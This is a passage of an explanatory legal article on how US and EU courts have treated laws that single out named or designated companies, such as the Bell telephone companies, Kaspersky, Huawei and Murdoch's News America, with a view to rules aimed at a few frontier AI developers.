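# Can the law single out a few AI companies? How courts have treated rules aimed at named or designated technology firms

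## How a law can single out a company, and the tests courts apply

Most business regulation applies to an activity. Aviation rules, for example, bind anyone who flies passengers. A smaller body of law applies to particular companies. Legislatures in the United States and the European Union have written rules that bind one telephone group, one video app or a few of the largest internet platforms, and some have recently begun writing rules for the few developers of the most capable AI models. In cases from other industries, courts on both sides of the Atlantic have considered whether a legislature or regulator may bind a few companies and leave the rest free, and the government has usually won. When it has lost, the problem has tended to be how the rule picked its targets or what it did to them.

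A law can single out companies in three ways. A *named-firm rule* is a statute that identifies the company it binds by name, as when Congress in 2024 wrote TikTok and its Chinese parent ByteDance into a law requiring the app's sale. Under *designation*, an official decides that a particular company meets a law's criteria and must follow its obligations, as when the European Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. A *threshold rule* binds every company above a stated number. For example, California's SB 53, an AI safety law of 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

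It also matters whether the group can change. An *open class* gains and loses members as facts change. If a law covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations, for example, a developer that crosses that threshold next year joins the class. A *closed class* is fixed on the day the law passes. Naming a firm nearly always closes the class, but a threshold can close it too if the legislature ties the number to a past date, as New Orleans once did with its hot-dog vendors.

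### Punishment without trial: the bill of attainder

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass a *bill of attainder*, a law that punishes an identifiable person or group without a trial. The name comes from England, where Parliament used such bills to execute people it thought a danger to the state, and a milder version, the bill of pains and penalties, to banish them or take away their vote. Chief Justice Earl Warren reviewed this history in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brown* (1965) and concluded that the ban protects the separation of powers. A legislature may write general rules but must leave it to others to decide who has broken them.

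The Americans who wrote the ban on bills of attainder knew the practice at first hand, because the states had used it against British loyalists during the Revolution. *Brief Amicus Curiae of Professor Matthew Steilen in Support of Petitioners* (2024), a legal historian's filing on TikTok's side, describes a Pennsylvania act that combined naming with something like designation. It declared several named people traitors unless they surrendered for trial, and let the state's executive council add names to the list. About 500 people were eventually attainted. Modern doctrine gives less weight to the executive's part in such schemes. The Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution lists a legislative act as the first element of an attainder, so a company that an official has put on a list will usually have to look to other protections.

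To win a challenge on this ground, a company must show both specificity and punishment, meaning that the statute picks out identifiable persons and punishes them. Judges take most of what they know about these two requirements from four Supreme Court cases.

*Cummings v. Missouri* (1867) established that a law can single out people without naming them. Missouri's 1865 constitution barred people from certain professions unless they swore they had taken no part in the rebellion against the Union. Cummings was a priest. The Court struck down the provision because it affected a known group, the clergy who had sided with the South and so could not truthfully take the oath, and because losing one's profession can be a punishment.

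*United States v. Lovett* (1946) is the clearest case of a law naming its targets. Members of Congress worried about "subversives" in government attached a clause to a 1943 spending act that cut off the pay of three federal employees, Goodwin Watson, William Dodd Jr. and Robert Morss Lovett, unless the President reappointed them with the Senate's consent. The clause didn't accuse them of anything, but the Court looked at the House debates, where members spoke of charges and guilt, and treated permanent exclusion from government service as a severe punishment.

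In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a 1959 statute that made it a crime for a Communist Party member to hold union office. A jury had convicted Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman and open Communist, after his union local elected him to its executive board. Congress wanted to prevent political strikes, but nobody charged that Brown had ever proposed one. The government argued that the statute was not a punishment because it looked to the future. The Court answered that prevention is one of the purposes of punishment. Congress could have barred anyone who committed certain acts or had certain characteristics and left courts to decide who those people were, but it had designated Communist Party members itself.

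The majority had some difficulty explaining why its reasoning would not also invalidate ordinary conflict-of-interest laws. A 1933 banking statute, for example, barred people in the securities underwriting business from serving as officers of certain banks. Warren answered that the banking statute used job titles as shorthand for a temptation that would affect anybody, whereas Party membership was not shorthand for a readiness to call political strikes. Justice Byron White, in dissent, saw no difference, because not every underwriter would abuse a seat at a bank and underwriters are not the only people with conflicts of interest. White had a point, and the line between the two kinds of law is still hard to draw.

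Warren drew a stronger comparison to an earlier case, *Communist Party v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1961). In that case, Congress had defined a type of foreign-controlled organization, and a board had found, after a full hearing and subject to court review, that the Party fit the definition. The class was open, so the Party could escape the designation by changing its conduct. The Court held that the scheme was not a bill of attainder, although everyone knew which organization Congress had in mind.

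The last of the four cases, *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), is the one the government cites most. After Richard Nixon resigned, he agreed with the head of the General Services Administration that his White House tapes would be destroyed when he died. Congress responded with a statute that named Nixon and put his presidential materials in government custody. Nixon objected that no other president had been treated this way. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the papers of the presidents from Hoover to Johnson were already safe in libraries, that only Nixon's needed urgent attention, and that the same act set up a commission to study rules for everyone else. It called Nixon "a legitimate class of one." The majority added that any group can say a law should have covered more people, and that if this were enough to make the law a bill of attainder, Congress could hardly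 legislate at all.

The opinion then set out three tests of punishment, which courts still use:

- The *historical* test compares the burden with those that legislatures used to impose as punishment: death, imprisonment, banishment, confiscation and, as an American addition, exclusion from an occupation.
- The *functional* test looks at the type and severity of the burden and asks whether it can reasonably be said to serve some purpose other than punishing.
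- The *motivational* test searches the legislative record for an intent to punish.

Nixon lost on all three tests. The statute provided for compensation if the materials turned out to be his property, so the Court did not treat it as a confiscation. It also served the Watergate prosecutions and the historical record, and the committee reports did not condemn Nixon's conduct. The Court also thought it useful to ask whether Congress had a less burdensome way to reach the same end. Justice John Paul Stevens thought a law that subjected one named man to such treatment raised serious questions, but he joined the result because Nixon had set himself apart from other presidents by resigning and accepting a pardon.

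Federal appeals courts treat none of the three tests as decisive, according to the Congressional Research Service. In practice they rely heavily on the functional test, which favors governments because a regulator can nearly always point to some harm it hopes to prevent. The motivational test is hard for challengers to meet. In 2009 Congress cut off federal money, by name, to ACORN, a community-organizing group, while members called it a "corrupt and criminal organization" in debate. A district judge ruled that the cutoff was a bill of attainder. The appeals court in New York reversed in 2010, holding that a "smattering" of hostile remarks did not prove that Congress as a whole meant to punish.

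Threshold rules can also satisfy the specificity element if the legislature writes them around one event. The Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska's Prince William Sound in 1989. The next year Congress closed the Sound to any vessel that had spilled more than a million gallons after March 22, 1989, which in effect meant that ship. The owner challenged the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bills of Attainder*, the appeals court accepted that the rule was specific but found no punishment, since Congress could reasonably think that such a ship, or the people who ran it, posed a greater risk than others. A numerical threshold therefore does not by itself take a law outside the clause. It helps much more if the threshold measures something a company can still change. In a 1984 case about student aid for men who had not registered for the military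 draft, the Supreme Court found no attainder partly because the men could still register and collect the money.

In 2014 the Congressional Research Service counted only five successful attainder claims in the Supreme Court's history. Three of them are *Cummings*, *Lovett* and *Brown*, and the other two, like *Cummings*, arose from loyalty oaths after the Civil War. According to the Heritage Foundation's *An excerpt from The Heritage Guide to the Constitution*, every law the Court has struck down as an attainder barred people from employment, and the Court has struck down none since 1965. The Court has never settled whether the clause protects corporations. Lower courts mostly assume that it does and then ask whether the burden would count as punishment for a business, which cannot go to prison and does not have a vocation in quite the way a person does.

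### Equal protection and the class of one

A company that objects to being singled out can also complain that the law leaves out its competitors. A law that omits cases posing the same problem it claims to address is *underinclusive*. Underinclusiveness is a question of *equal protection*, the constitutional rule that differences in treatment need a sufficient public reason. The Fourteenth Amendment imposes this rule on the states, and courts read the same rule into the Fifth Amendment for the federal government. In *Brown*, the Court said that an attainder does not depend on underinclusiveness, and that the three men in *Lovett* would have won even if nobody else in government had fitted the description.

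Courts apply *rational-basis review* to ordinary economic regulation, meaning they uphold a law if any conceivable legitimate reason supports it. The legislature need not have had that reason in mind, and the challenger must show that no such reason exists. Courts apply a stricter test to laws that classify by race and a few other characteristics, but not to laws that classify companies by size or the kind of product they sell.

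For about twenty years there was one exception, which concerned a named company. Illinois licensed "currency exchanges", small shops that cashed checks and sold money orders, after some had opened in the 1930s without enough capital to protect customers. The licensing act of 1943 barred exchanges from sharing premises with another business, but it exempted money orders issued by American Express. A partnership called Bondified Systems wanted to sell money orders through drugstores and groceries, as American Express did, but the act prevented it. Illinois defended the exemption by pointing to American Express's size and solvency.

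In *Morey v. Doud* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Bondified because the exemption for American Express did not fit the state's reason for it. American Express would stay exempt even if it became insolvent, while a competitor that grew just as large and sound would stay regulated, so the act gave a closed class a commercial advantage. The Court accepted that a legislature may treat large firms differently from small ones where size is an index of the harm, and it cited with approval an old decision that let a city exempt one named railroad from its speed limit for trains. It objected to the use of a company's name in place of characteristics that the company might lose and others might acquire.

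*New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976) ended the exception. New Orleans had banned pushcart food vendors from the French Quarter to protect its charm for tourists, but it spared anyone who had worked there continuously for eight years before January 1, 1972. Two vendors qualified. Nancy Dukes, who had worked there for two years, did not qualify, and no newcomer ever could because the cut-off date had passed. An appeals court relied on *Morey* and ruled for Dukes. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a city may address a problem in stages and that New Orleans could rationally start with the newer carts.

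The justices then overruled *Morey*, calling it the only decision in half a century to strike down a purely economic regulation solely on equal-protection grounds. In *New Orleans v. Dukes*, an edited version of the opinion for students, Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) ask whether it would have mattered if the city had exempted the hot-dog company by name. The answer appears to be no, because the Court considered the two cases essentially indistinguishable and the law in *Morey* did name a company. *Morey*'s reasoning on closed classes is still a good guide for drafters, even though courts will no longer enforce it under rational-basis review.

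The same amendment allows claims by a *class of one*, a single person or company that says the government treated it differently from others in the same position. Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement, although it asked other owners for 15 feet, and she said the reason was spite over a lawsuit she had won. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court let her suit go ahead. A plaintiff must show that the government intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position, with no rational basis. The Court noted that the number of people in a class does not matter to the analysis, so the complaint could describe a class of one or of five (U.S. Supreme Court, 2000).

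Five AI companies could therefore bring such a claim, but it would be hard to win. They would have to find a competitor outside the rule that resembled them in every respect relevant to its purpose, and then disprove every plausible reason for the difference in treatment. The claim is also narrower when the government acts as an employer rather than a lawmaker. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend it to public employees, and at least one federal appeals court has since refused to extend it to government contractors for the same reason.

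Laws that single out a particular target have also survived a broader challenge. In 2012 Congress passed a statute about a single lawsuit, identified by its docket number, so that victims of terrorism could collect from assets of Iran's central bank. The bank argued that a law must be general to count as legislation. *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* recounts, with some regret, that the Supreme Court quickly rejected this argument, reasoning that legislatures usually act through general laws but may do otherwise.

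### When the rule burdens speech

When a law that singles out a company also burdens its speech, courts replace the lenient test with *heightened scrutiny*, which has two levels. *Strict scrutiny*, the usual test for laws that regulate speech because of its subject or viewpoint, requires the law to be the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. *Intermediate scrutiny*, for laws that apply regardless of content, requires the law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict speech no more than necessary to serve it. Under both, the government has to prove its case, and a reason that a judge could merely imagine is not enough.

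Singling out companies can trigger heightened scrutiny even when a law does not mention content. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, in part because its exemption for the first $100,000 of purchases left only a handful of newspapers paying. The law used a threshold, and a tax on steel with the same exemption would easily have been upheld. The federal appeals court in Washington applied similar reasoning to TikTok in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), the court applied heightened scrutiny because the statute singled out a company engaged in expressive activity, and it treated the equal-protection claim as nearly the same inquiry. The court still upheld the law. For a company that publishes, or can argue that it does, the first dispute is therefore often over whether the rule affects speech at all.

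### What an official owes a company before listing it

Due process, the guarantee that government will not take life, liberty or property without fair procedure, requires little of a legislature. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that Colorado could raise the tax valuation of all property in Denver without hearing each owner, because people affected by a general rule can protect themselves by voting. Due process requires more when an official decides something about one company based on facts particular to it.

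Courts then decide how much procedure the company gets by weighing three factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Harm to reputation alone is not enough. The company has to show that the label also deprived it of something the law protects, such as property or the right to do business.

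In national-security cases, due process has a fairly definite minimum. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind-farm sites in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy uses, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls should have had notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, though classified material could stay secret. The same court had decided in 2001 that the State Department must normally give notice before it labels a group a foreign terrorist organization, unless it can show that early warning would damage security or foreign policy. Federal statutes also let courts set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary or as outside the powers Congress granted, and a listed company will often do better with that argument than with a constitutional one.

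### The European Union's tests

EU law has no ban on bills of attainder, and EU sanctions regulations routinely name people and companies. A company that objects to being singled out relies instead on general principles that bind both the EU's legislature and its executive, the European Commission.

In EU law, the closest counterpart to equal protection is the principle of *equal treatment*. It requires comparable situations to be treated alike, and different situations differently, unless there is an objective justification. The steelmaker Arcelor invoked the principle because the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel plants but not chemicals or aluminium. In 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed that the sectors were comparable. It still upheld the scheme, since a new and complicated system could reasonably begin with some industries and expand later. The outcome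 resembles that of *Dukes*, but the EU legislature had the burden of showing that its choice rested on objective criteria, whereas an American city could have relied on any reason a judge could conceive.

*Proportionality* requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and impose burdens in proportion to its benefit. It has no exact American counterpart in economic cases. The EU Court of Justice is much more lenient toward broad legislative choices and intervenes only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. It used that standard in 2010 to uphold price caps on mobile roaming.

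Designation decisions must also meet procedural duties. The EU treaties require the EU to give reasons full enough for the company to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before any individual measure that would harm the person concerned. A court can annul a decision that breaches these duties. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the listing of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because he was on a United Nations terrorism list, because the EU had not told him what the evidence against him was. The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

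A company can bring any of these complaints through an *action for annulment*, which asks the EU courts to cancel a decision. It has a little over two months to file. The case goes to the General Court, with an appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The possible grounds are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of a rule made under them, and misuse of powers. A company can always challenge a decision addressed to itself. To challenge legislation, it must show "direct and individual concern", which since 1963 has meant being affected almost as if the act had been addressed to it by name. A rule written for one company is therefore easier to challenge directly than a threshold that happens to cover five. Those five will generally have to wait for a decision applying the threshold to them, then challenge that decision by arguing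 that the underlying rule is unlawful. They must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

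## Companies named in statutes and upheld: the Bell companies, Kaspersky and Huawei

The Supreme Court developed its attainder tests in cases about priests, federal employees, a union officer and a former president. Lower courts have had to decide how those tests apply to companies. Three statutes passed between 1996 and 2018 raised that question directly, because in each one Congress named technology companies and limited the business they could do. The government eventually won all three disputes, but it lost the Bell case in the trial court, and judges dissented in two of the appeals.

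### The Bell telephone companies

For most of the twentieth century AT&T and its affiliates, together called the Bell System, provided most local and long-distance telephone service in the United States. The Department of Justice sued AT&T in 1974 for using its local monopolies to take over neighboring markets. Rival long-distance carriers needed AT&T's local wires to reach customers, so AT&T could hamper them by delaying or refusing access. It could also use monopoly profits to subsidize its own services. In 1982 AT&T settled by agreeing to give up its local companies, which became seven regional firms, the "Baby Bells". Each still had a local monopoly, so the settlement also barred them from long distance, equipment manufacturing and information services. Harold Greene, a federal judge in Washington, supervised these limits for more than a decade and lifted the one on information services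 in 1991.

Congress replaced the settlement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Much of the Act applied to every established local telephone company, but a group of "special provisions" applied only to twenty Bell operating companies, which Congress listed by name. These provisions were *line-of-business restrictions*, which keep a company out of a particular business but leave it free to carry on its others. A Bell company could sell long-distance service outside its home region at once. Inside the region, it first had to persuade the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it had opened its local network to rivals, partly by meeting a checklist of fourteen items. It had to do the same before making telephone equipment. Until February 2000, it could publish news or databases over its own telephone lines only through a separate affiliate or a joint venture. The country had more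 than 1,300 local telephone companies, and the others faced none of these limits.

SBC, the Bell company for Texas and neighboring states, applied to sell long-distance service in Oklahoma, and the FCC refused in June 1997. Six days later SBC sued in a federal court in Texas. On December 31, Judge Joe Kendall struck down the special provisions as a bill of attainder and left the rest of the Act in force. Fortnightly's *Texas Judge Rips Telecom Act Finds Prejudice Against Baby Bells* reports that Kendall found the checklist full of arbitrary standards and concluded that Congress was punishing the Bell companies for "the sins of AT&T". The victory was awkward because, as Brown (1998) pointed out in *Court declares portions of Telecom Act unconstitutional*, the older restrictions might come back if the new ones fell.

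BellSouth, another of the regional firms, had meanwhile challenged the limit on electronic publishing before the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In *BellSouth Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, decided in May 1998, the court upheld the limit by two votes to one. Nobody disputed that the limit was specific, so the question was whether it was a punishment. Judge Stephen Williams compared it with the laws that kept commercial banks out of investment banking and with the FCC's ownership rules for broadcasters. Those measures also shut easily identified companies out of a business, and nobody had suggested that they were attainders. BellSouth's burden was lighter still, because it could publish over the same telephone lines through a subsidiary that kept its books, staff and property separate.

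BellSouth's best evidence was that the Justice Department had asked in 1987 for an end to the information-services ban, and that in 1993 the D.C. Circuit itself had found persuasive evidence that the Bell companies would be unable to discriminate against rival services. Williams answered that Congress may read evidence differently from a court, and that the limit would look punitive only if the risk were so feeble that nobody could reasonably assert it except as a smokescreen.

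BellSouth also pointed to GTE, a large telephone company that had never belonged to AT&T and that Congress had left off the list. GTE had 18.4 million lines to BellSouth's 24.5 million. The court found a geographic reason for the omission. GTE's lines were spread over 27 states, while BellSouth's were concentrated in nine, so a Bell company more often controlled both ends of a call. GTE was also the dominant local company only in Hawaii. Elsewhere, state regulators could compare its costs with those of its neighbors and catch any attempt to hide publishing costs in telephone bills. The court said this was a closer review than the rational-basis test requires, because under the attainder clause a purpose must be nonpunitive as well as reasonable.

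In the same case, BellSouth argued on free-speech grounds that a limit on named publishers called for strict scrutiny. All three judges applied intermediate scrutiny instead, because Congress was worried about the Bell companies' control of the wires and nothing suggested that it cared what they would publish. In the court's view, naming a speaker triggers strict scrutiny only when the choice of speaker looks like a way of choosing among messages.

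Judge David Sentelle dissented on the attainder claim. He argued that if some feature of a telephone company made it a danger to competition, Congress could have described that feature and let courts decide which companies had it. GTE or Sprint might well have qualified. To Sentelle, a list of names suggested that Congress was punishing past conduct. In a later case, he said Congress could have restricted local telephone companies above a certain size or degree of market dominance, a threshold rule that would have met his objection.

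### Why a way out mattered

In September 1998 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed Judge Kendall, again by two votes to one. Judge Grady Jolly's opinion in *SBC Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998) gave four reasons why the special provisions were not punishment and called two of them perhaps the most important.

One of those two was that a Bell company could enter long distance as soon as it met the criteria. The priests in *Cummings* and the employees in *Lovett* had lost their work for good, because of things they had done and could not undo. The Supreme Court had relied on the same distinction in its 1984 student-aid case. A legislature that wants to punish past conduct has no reason to lift a restriction when a present danger ends, so a restriction that ends with the danger looks like regulation.

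Jolly's other leading reason was that the provisions were part of a bargain. The Bell companies had escaped Judge Greene's supervision and gained immediate access to some long-distance markets, and in return they accepted conditions on entering the rest. SBC's chairman had praised the Act as "landmark legislation" and said the company was happy with the pathways it offered into long distance. Jolly also relied on the provisions' purpose of fair competition and on a legislative record that showed no clear sign Congress meant to punish. Any company with a monopoly over local wires would have been tempted to abuse it, much as any underwriter might be tempted to abuse a position at a bank.

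Judge Jerry Smith, in dissent, accused the majority of inventing an exception for well-intentioned punishment. *Brown* had already held that prevention is one of the purposes of punishment, and had noted that some old attainders let their targets escape punishment, for example by swearing allegiance to the government. The historical record supports Smith on the last point. Steilen found that many English attainders were conditional, and that even Americans who favored attainders thought the accused should have a chance to surrender and claim a trial.

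A way out therefore cannot by itself turn a punishment into a regulation. The Bell companies' way out was different because it was connected to the harm. An attainted person had to submit to trial or change sides, whereas a Bell company had to let rivals use its wires, which removed the main reason for keeping it out of long distance.

When the Fifth Circuit ruled, the FCC had not approved any Bell application to enter long distance, according to Benton's *Regional Bells Lose an Appeal Over Service*. The judges acknowledged that the criteria for approval were stiff but saw no sign that they were impossible to meet. The FCC approved its first application, from Bell Atlantic in New York, in December 1999, and later approved others.

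The D.C. Circuit also reviewed the long-distance restriction, a harder case than electronic publishing because the restriction had no end date and a company needed the FCC's permission to escape it. In a separate decision also titled *BellSouth Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), Judge Harry Edwards upheld the restriction, mainly because the Bell companies could escape it and their networks had unusual reach. He observed that a chemical manufacturer could not call environmental rules for its industry a punishment when it could keep producing by installing the right controls. Sentelle still thought the provision was an attainder and agreed only with the result.

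Edwards also compared the Act with the old settlement, under which no Bell company had ever won permission to offer ordinary long-distance service. BellSouth objected that the proper comparison was with other telephone companies. The court replied by quoting BellSouth's own lawyer, the Harvard professor Laurence Tribe, who had told a House subcommittee in 1990 that Congress could replace the settlement's restrictions with equivalent or lighter ones aimed at the same companies. The comparison with the settlement helps the government only where a company is already under restrictions. Any new burden would leave a previously unregulated company worse off, so a court would have to justify it on other grounds.

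BellSouth and US West, another regional firm, asked the Supreme Court to review the electronic-publishing decision. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Communications Commission in Opposition* opposed review, and the Court denied it.

### Kaspersky and the functional test

Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company based in Moscow, sold its products to US agencies and to customers in some 200 countries and territories. In 2017 officials and members of Congress began to worry that the Russian government could use those products to get into federal computers. Antivirus software needs broad access to the machines it protects, and Russian law lets the intelligence services compel help from companies like Kaspersky, so the company might be dangerous even if it didn't want to be. At one hearing Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether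 they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no.

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered most agencies to begin removing Kaspersky products within 90 days and gave the company about two months to respond. Before the department made its order final, Congress passed a broader ban as section 1634 of the annual defense act. From October 2018 no federal agency could use any hardware, software or service from Kaspersky or from companies it controlled.

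Kaspersky sued over both the department's order and the statute. The courts dismissed the suit against the department without considering its merits, because the statute already covered everything in the order and a victory would have changed nothing. Once Congress had named Kaspersky, the company could no longer win with the usual arguments against an agency's decision and had to show that the statute was unconstitutional.

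The D.C. Circuit's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) explains in unusual detail how the functional test for punishment applies to a company. Under Judge David Tatel's approach, a court identifies the law's purpose and its burden, then weighs one against the other to detect a hidden wish to punish. A poor fit between burden and purpose is evidence of such a wish but does not by itself make a law unconstitutional, and Congress need not choose the mildest measure available. A law fails when the burden is so disproportionate that it "belies any purported nonpunitive goals."

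Tatel took that phrase from *Foretich v. United States* (2003), in which the same court struck down a law Congress had passed about one family's custody dispute. The law barred a father accused of sexually abusing his daughter from visiting her without her consent. The judges could not explain so narrow a law except as a condemnation of the father.

Congress can lighten a burden under this test by setting an end date, providing procedural safeguards, letting the target free itself by changing its conduct, or imposing conditions instead of a ban. Leaving out others who pose the same danger counts against a law. Tatel admitted that the cases do not say how heavy a burden is too heavy. The standard is looser than strict scrutiny but tougher than rational-basis review in one important respect, because the nonpunitive purpose has to be the actual one.

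The ban on Kaspersky lacked most of the features that had softened the Bell restrictions. The court acknowledged that the Bell cases had been easier because those companies had "escape hatches" and Kaspersky had none. But it still thought the burden small, because the government had stopped only its own use of the products and everyone else could go on buying them.

The court rejected the milder alternatives Kaspersky proposed. It reasoned that an end date on the ban would have left federal computers exposed later, and that a condition requiring the company to leave Russia would have replaced one heavy burden with another. Kaspersky's most promising suggestion was debarment, the ordinary process for excluding a contractor, which includes procedural protections. But the court said debarment blocks only future contracts, so agencies would not have had to remove software they had already bought,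 and Kaspersky would still have lost its federal sales.

Kaspersky also argued that Congress should have written a general rule for every cybersecurity company with operations or servers in Russia. The court rejected this argument, with reasoning close to the Supreme Court's in the case about Nixon's papers. Experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky in particular, its Russian ties differed in kind and degree from those of other companies, and the same section ordered a wider review of how agencies remove suspect products. Congress could therefore address the most urgent case first and the others later.

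Kaspersky's remaining argument was that Congress had branded it disloyal, as earlier legislatures had branded Confederate sympathizers and suspected subversives. Tatel replied that corporations do not feel such burdens as "living, breathing human beings" do. A person labeled a traitor may lose the respect of neighbors and family in what is probably the only country where that person can vote. A corporation's reputation is an asset that it manages and makes money from. Similarly, under American libel law, a company that sues over a false statement can recover only lost profits. The court described the ban as "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere."

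That description seems too mild for this company. Kaspersky sold protection against hackers, so a declaration by Congress that its software endangered computers damaged what it was selling. The court accepted that the ban might seriously hurt Kaspersky's finances and reputation, and it left open the possibility that Congress could brand a corporation severely enough to punish it. Other customers could still buy Kaspersky products at the time, but in 2024 the Commerce Department, acting under separate powers, barred the company from selling its software in the United States.

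The decision also shows that a law can survive an attainder claim without proof that the testimony behind it was true. The trial judge had dismissed Kaspersky's case before any trial of the facts. The appeals court reviewed the hearings to see what Congress had been told, but expressly declined to rely on the testimony as true. Kaspersky therefore never got a ruling on whether its software was dangerous. For the attainder claim, it was enough that Congress had heard substantial warnings and had responded in a way that fitted them.

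### Huawei and ZTE

Congress went further in the next year's defense act. Section 889 named Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, and barred federal agencies from buying equipment or services that relied substantially on their products. It also barred agencies from contracting with companies that used such equipment, so a contractor might have to remove Huawei equipment from its own offices. Recipients of federal grants and loans could not spend the money on the equipment either.

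The section also covered video-surveillance equipment from three other Chinese firms, and it let the Secretary of Defense add more companies with ties to the Chinese government. Its mix of names chosen by a legislature and names added by an official resembles the Pennsylvania act of the Revolutionary War, though the consequences were far milder.

Huawei sued in a federal court in eastern Texas in March 2019. In February 2020, in *Huawei v. United States*, Judge Amos Mazzant ruled for the government without a trial. Huawei had stressed that this law reached much further than the Kaspersky ban, but Mazzant concluded that Congress was still deciding how to spend federal money, and that no company has a constitutional right to federal contracts. Huawei remained free to sell to other American customers and to the rest of the world.

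The law also had a long record behind it. The House Intelligence Committee had investigated both companies and in 2012 had urged the government to keep their equipment out of sensitive systems. Agencies could obtain temporary waivers, and the bans took effect in stages, but Huawei had no procedure for getting off the list. Mazzant's ruling is one trial judge's decision, which other courts need not follow, so its extension of *Kaspersky* to a company's dealings with private contractors has less authority than the D.C. Circuit's own reasoning.

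### What the government had to show

All three laws were aimed at a continuing risk, although after *Brown* that aim cannot by itself make a law constitutional. It helped that the risk came from each company's present position. The Bell companies owned the local wires, and Kaspersky and Huawei were subject to the laws of governments that the United States regarded as hostile. In *Brown* and *Lovett*, by contrast, Congress had inferred danger from people's political beliefs and associations. This distinction is real but imperfect, since a company's home country is also a kind of association, and members of Congress discussed Eugene Kaspersky's education at a KGB institute.

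None of the rulings on the Bell companies, Kaspersky and Huawei approved a statute that permanently shut a named company out of the entire American market. The Bell companies lost access to whole markets but could regain it by meeting conditions. Kaspersky and Huawei could do nothing to lift the restrictions on them, but they lost only the government's business and, in Huawei's case, that of some recipients of government money. TikTok's supporters argued in 2024 that *Kaspersky* did not settle the TikTok case.

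Judges deferred heavily to Congress on the evidence. They accepted its view of the Bell companies even though the Justice Department and the courts had reached contrary conclusions. They still looked for some sign of an inquiry in the record, and found one each time. A statute that named a company without hearings, and was defended on grounds its lawyers thought of later, would be more vulnerable to challenge, because courts applying the functional test look for the purpose Congress actually had.

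### Does the clause protect companies at all?

The D.C. Circuit has never decided whether corporations can invoke the ban on bills of attainder. It assumed so in both Bell cases, where the parties agreed on the point, and again for Kaspersky, where the government chose not to contest it. The Fifth Circuit made the same assumption and thought it probably correct, because companies have rights to free speech, equal protection, due process and protection against double jeopardy. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2002 that companies can invoke the ban, in a case about the electric utility Consolidated Edison. The Supreme Court has only hinted at an answer. In a 1995 opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia, discussing attainder cases, referred to laws that burden "a single individual or firm".

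The wording of the Constitution favors the companies because it bans bills of attainder without specifying whom they might harm. If the ban exists to stop legislatures from acting as courts, as Chief Justice Warren wrote in *Brown*, it should not matter whether the target is a person or a business. Judge Smith extended this reasoning in the Texas case, arguing that even if the Bell companies had consented to their restrictions, their consent could not give Congress a power it did not have.

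The history supports the opposite view, since nearly all the old punishments could be imposed only on human beings. Judge Williams saw a stronger case for companies with few owners, because a fine on such a company would fall on a small, identifiable group of people. Even then, a ban on a line of business might do those owners little harm if they could pursue it outside the company.

The government has so far had little reason to argue that the clause does not protect corporations, because courts have kept finding that the laws at issue were not punishment. It would need that argument much more if Congress permanently banned a named company from its only business after hearings full of accusations. The difference between people and companies also matters in deciding what counts as punishment, and it helped to defeat Kaspersky's claim. A company may therefore be entitled to bring the claim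 and still find that most of the harm it suffers does not count.

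## Targeted laws that ran into trouble: News America, Consolidated Edison, Walmart and Planned Parenthood

Between 1988 and 2007, federal appeals courts ruled against three laws, each aimed at a single company. The law aimed at News America burdened speech, the one aimed at Consolidated Edison punished the utility for an accident, and the one aimed at Walmart conflicted with a federal statute. In December 2025 another appeals court refused to block a fourth law, which cut off public money to Planned Parenthood. Only the Consolidated Edison law named its target. The other three each used general wording that fitted one organization almost exactly.

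### Rupert Murdoch's waivers

Since 1975 the FCC had barred anyone from owning a daily newspaper and a television station in the same community, so that the public would hear from more than one owner. The agency could grant temporary waivers, usually to give a buyer time to sell one of the two. Rupert Murdoch's News America owned the *New York Post* and the *Boston Herald* when another Murdoch company, Fox, bought television stations in both cities. The FCC gave Fox two years to comply in New York and 18 months in Boston.

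In November 1987 a foundation supported by many publishers and broadcasters asked the FCC to repeal the rule. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, whom the *Herald* had often criticized, expected Murdoch to seek extensions of his waivers until the FCC decided. At Kennedy's urging, Senator Ernest Hollings added a clause to a 471-page spending bill that Congress passed on December 22. The clause barred the FCC from spending money to reconsider the rule or extend "current grants of temporary waivers". When the bill passed, only Murdoch's companies held such waivers. No committee had discussed the clause, and its sponsors had apparently not told either of New York's senators about it.

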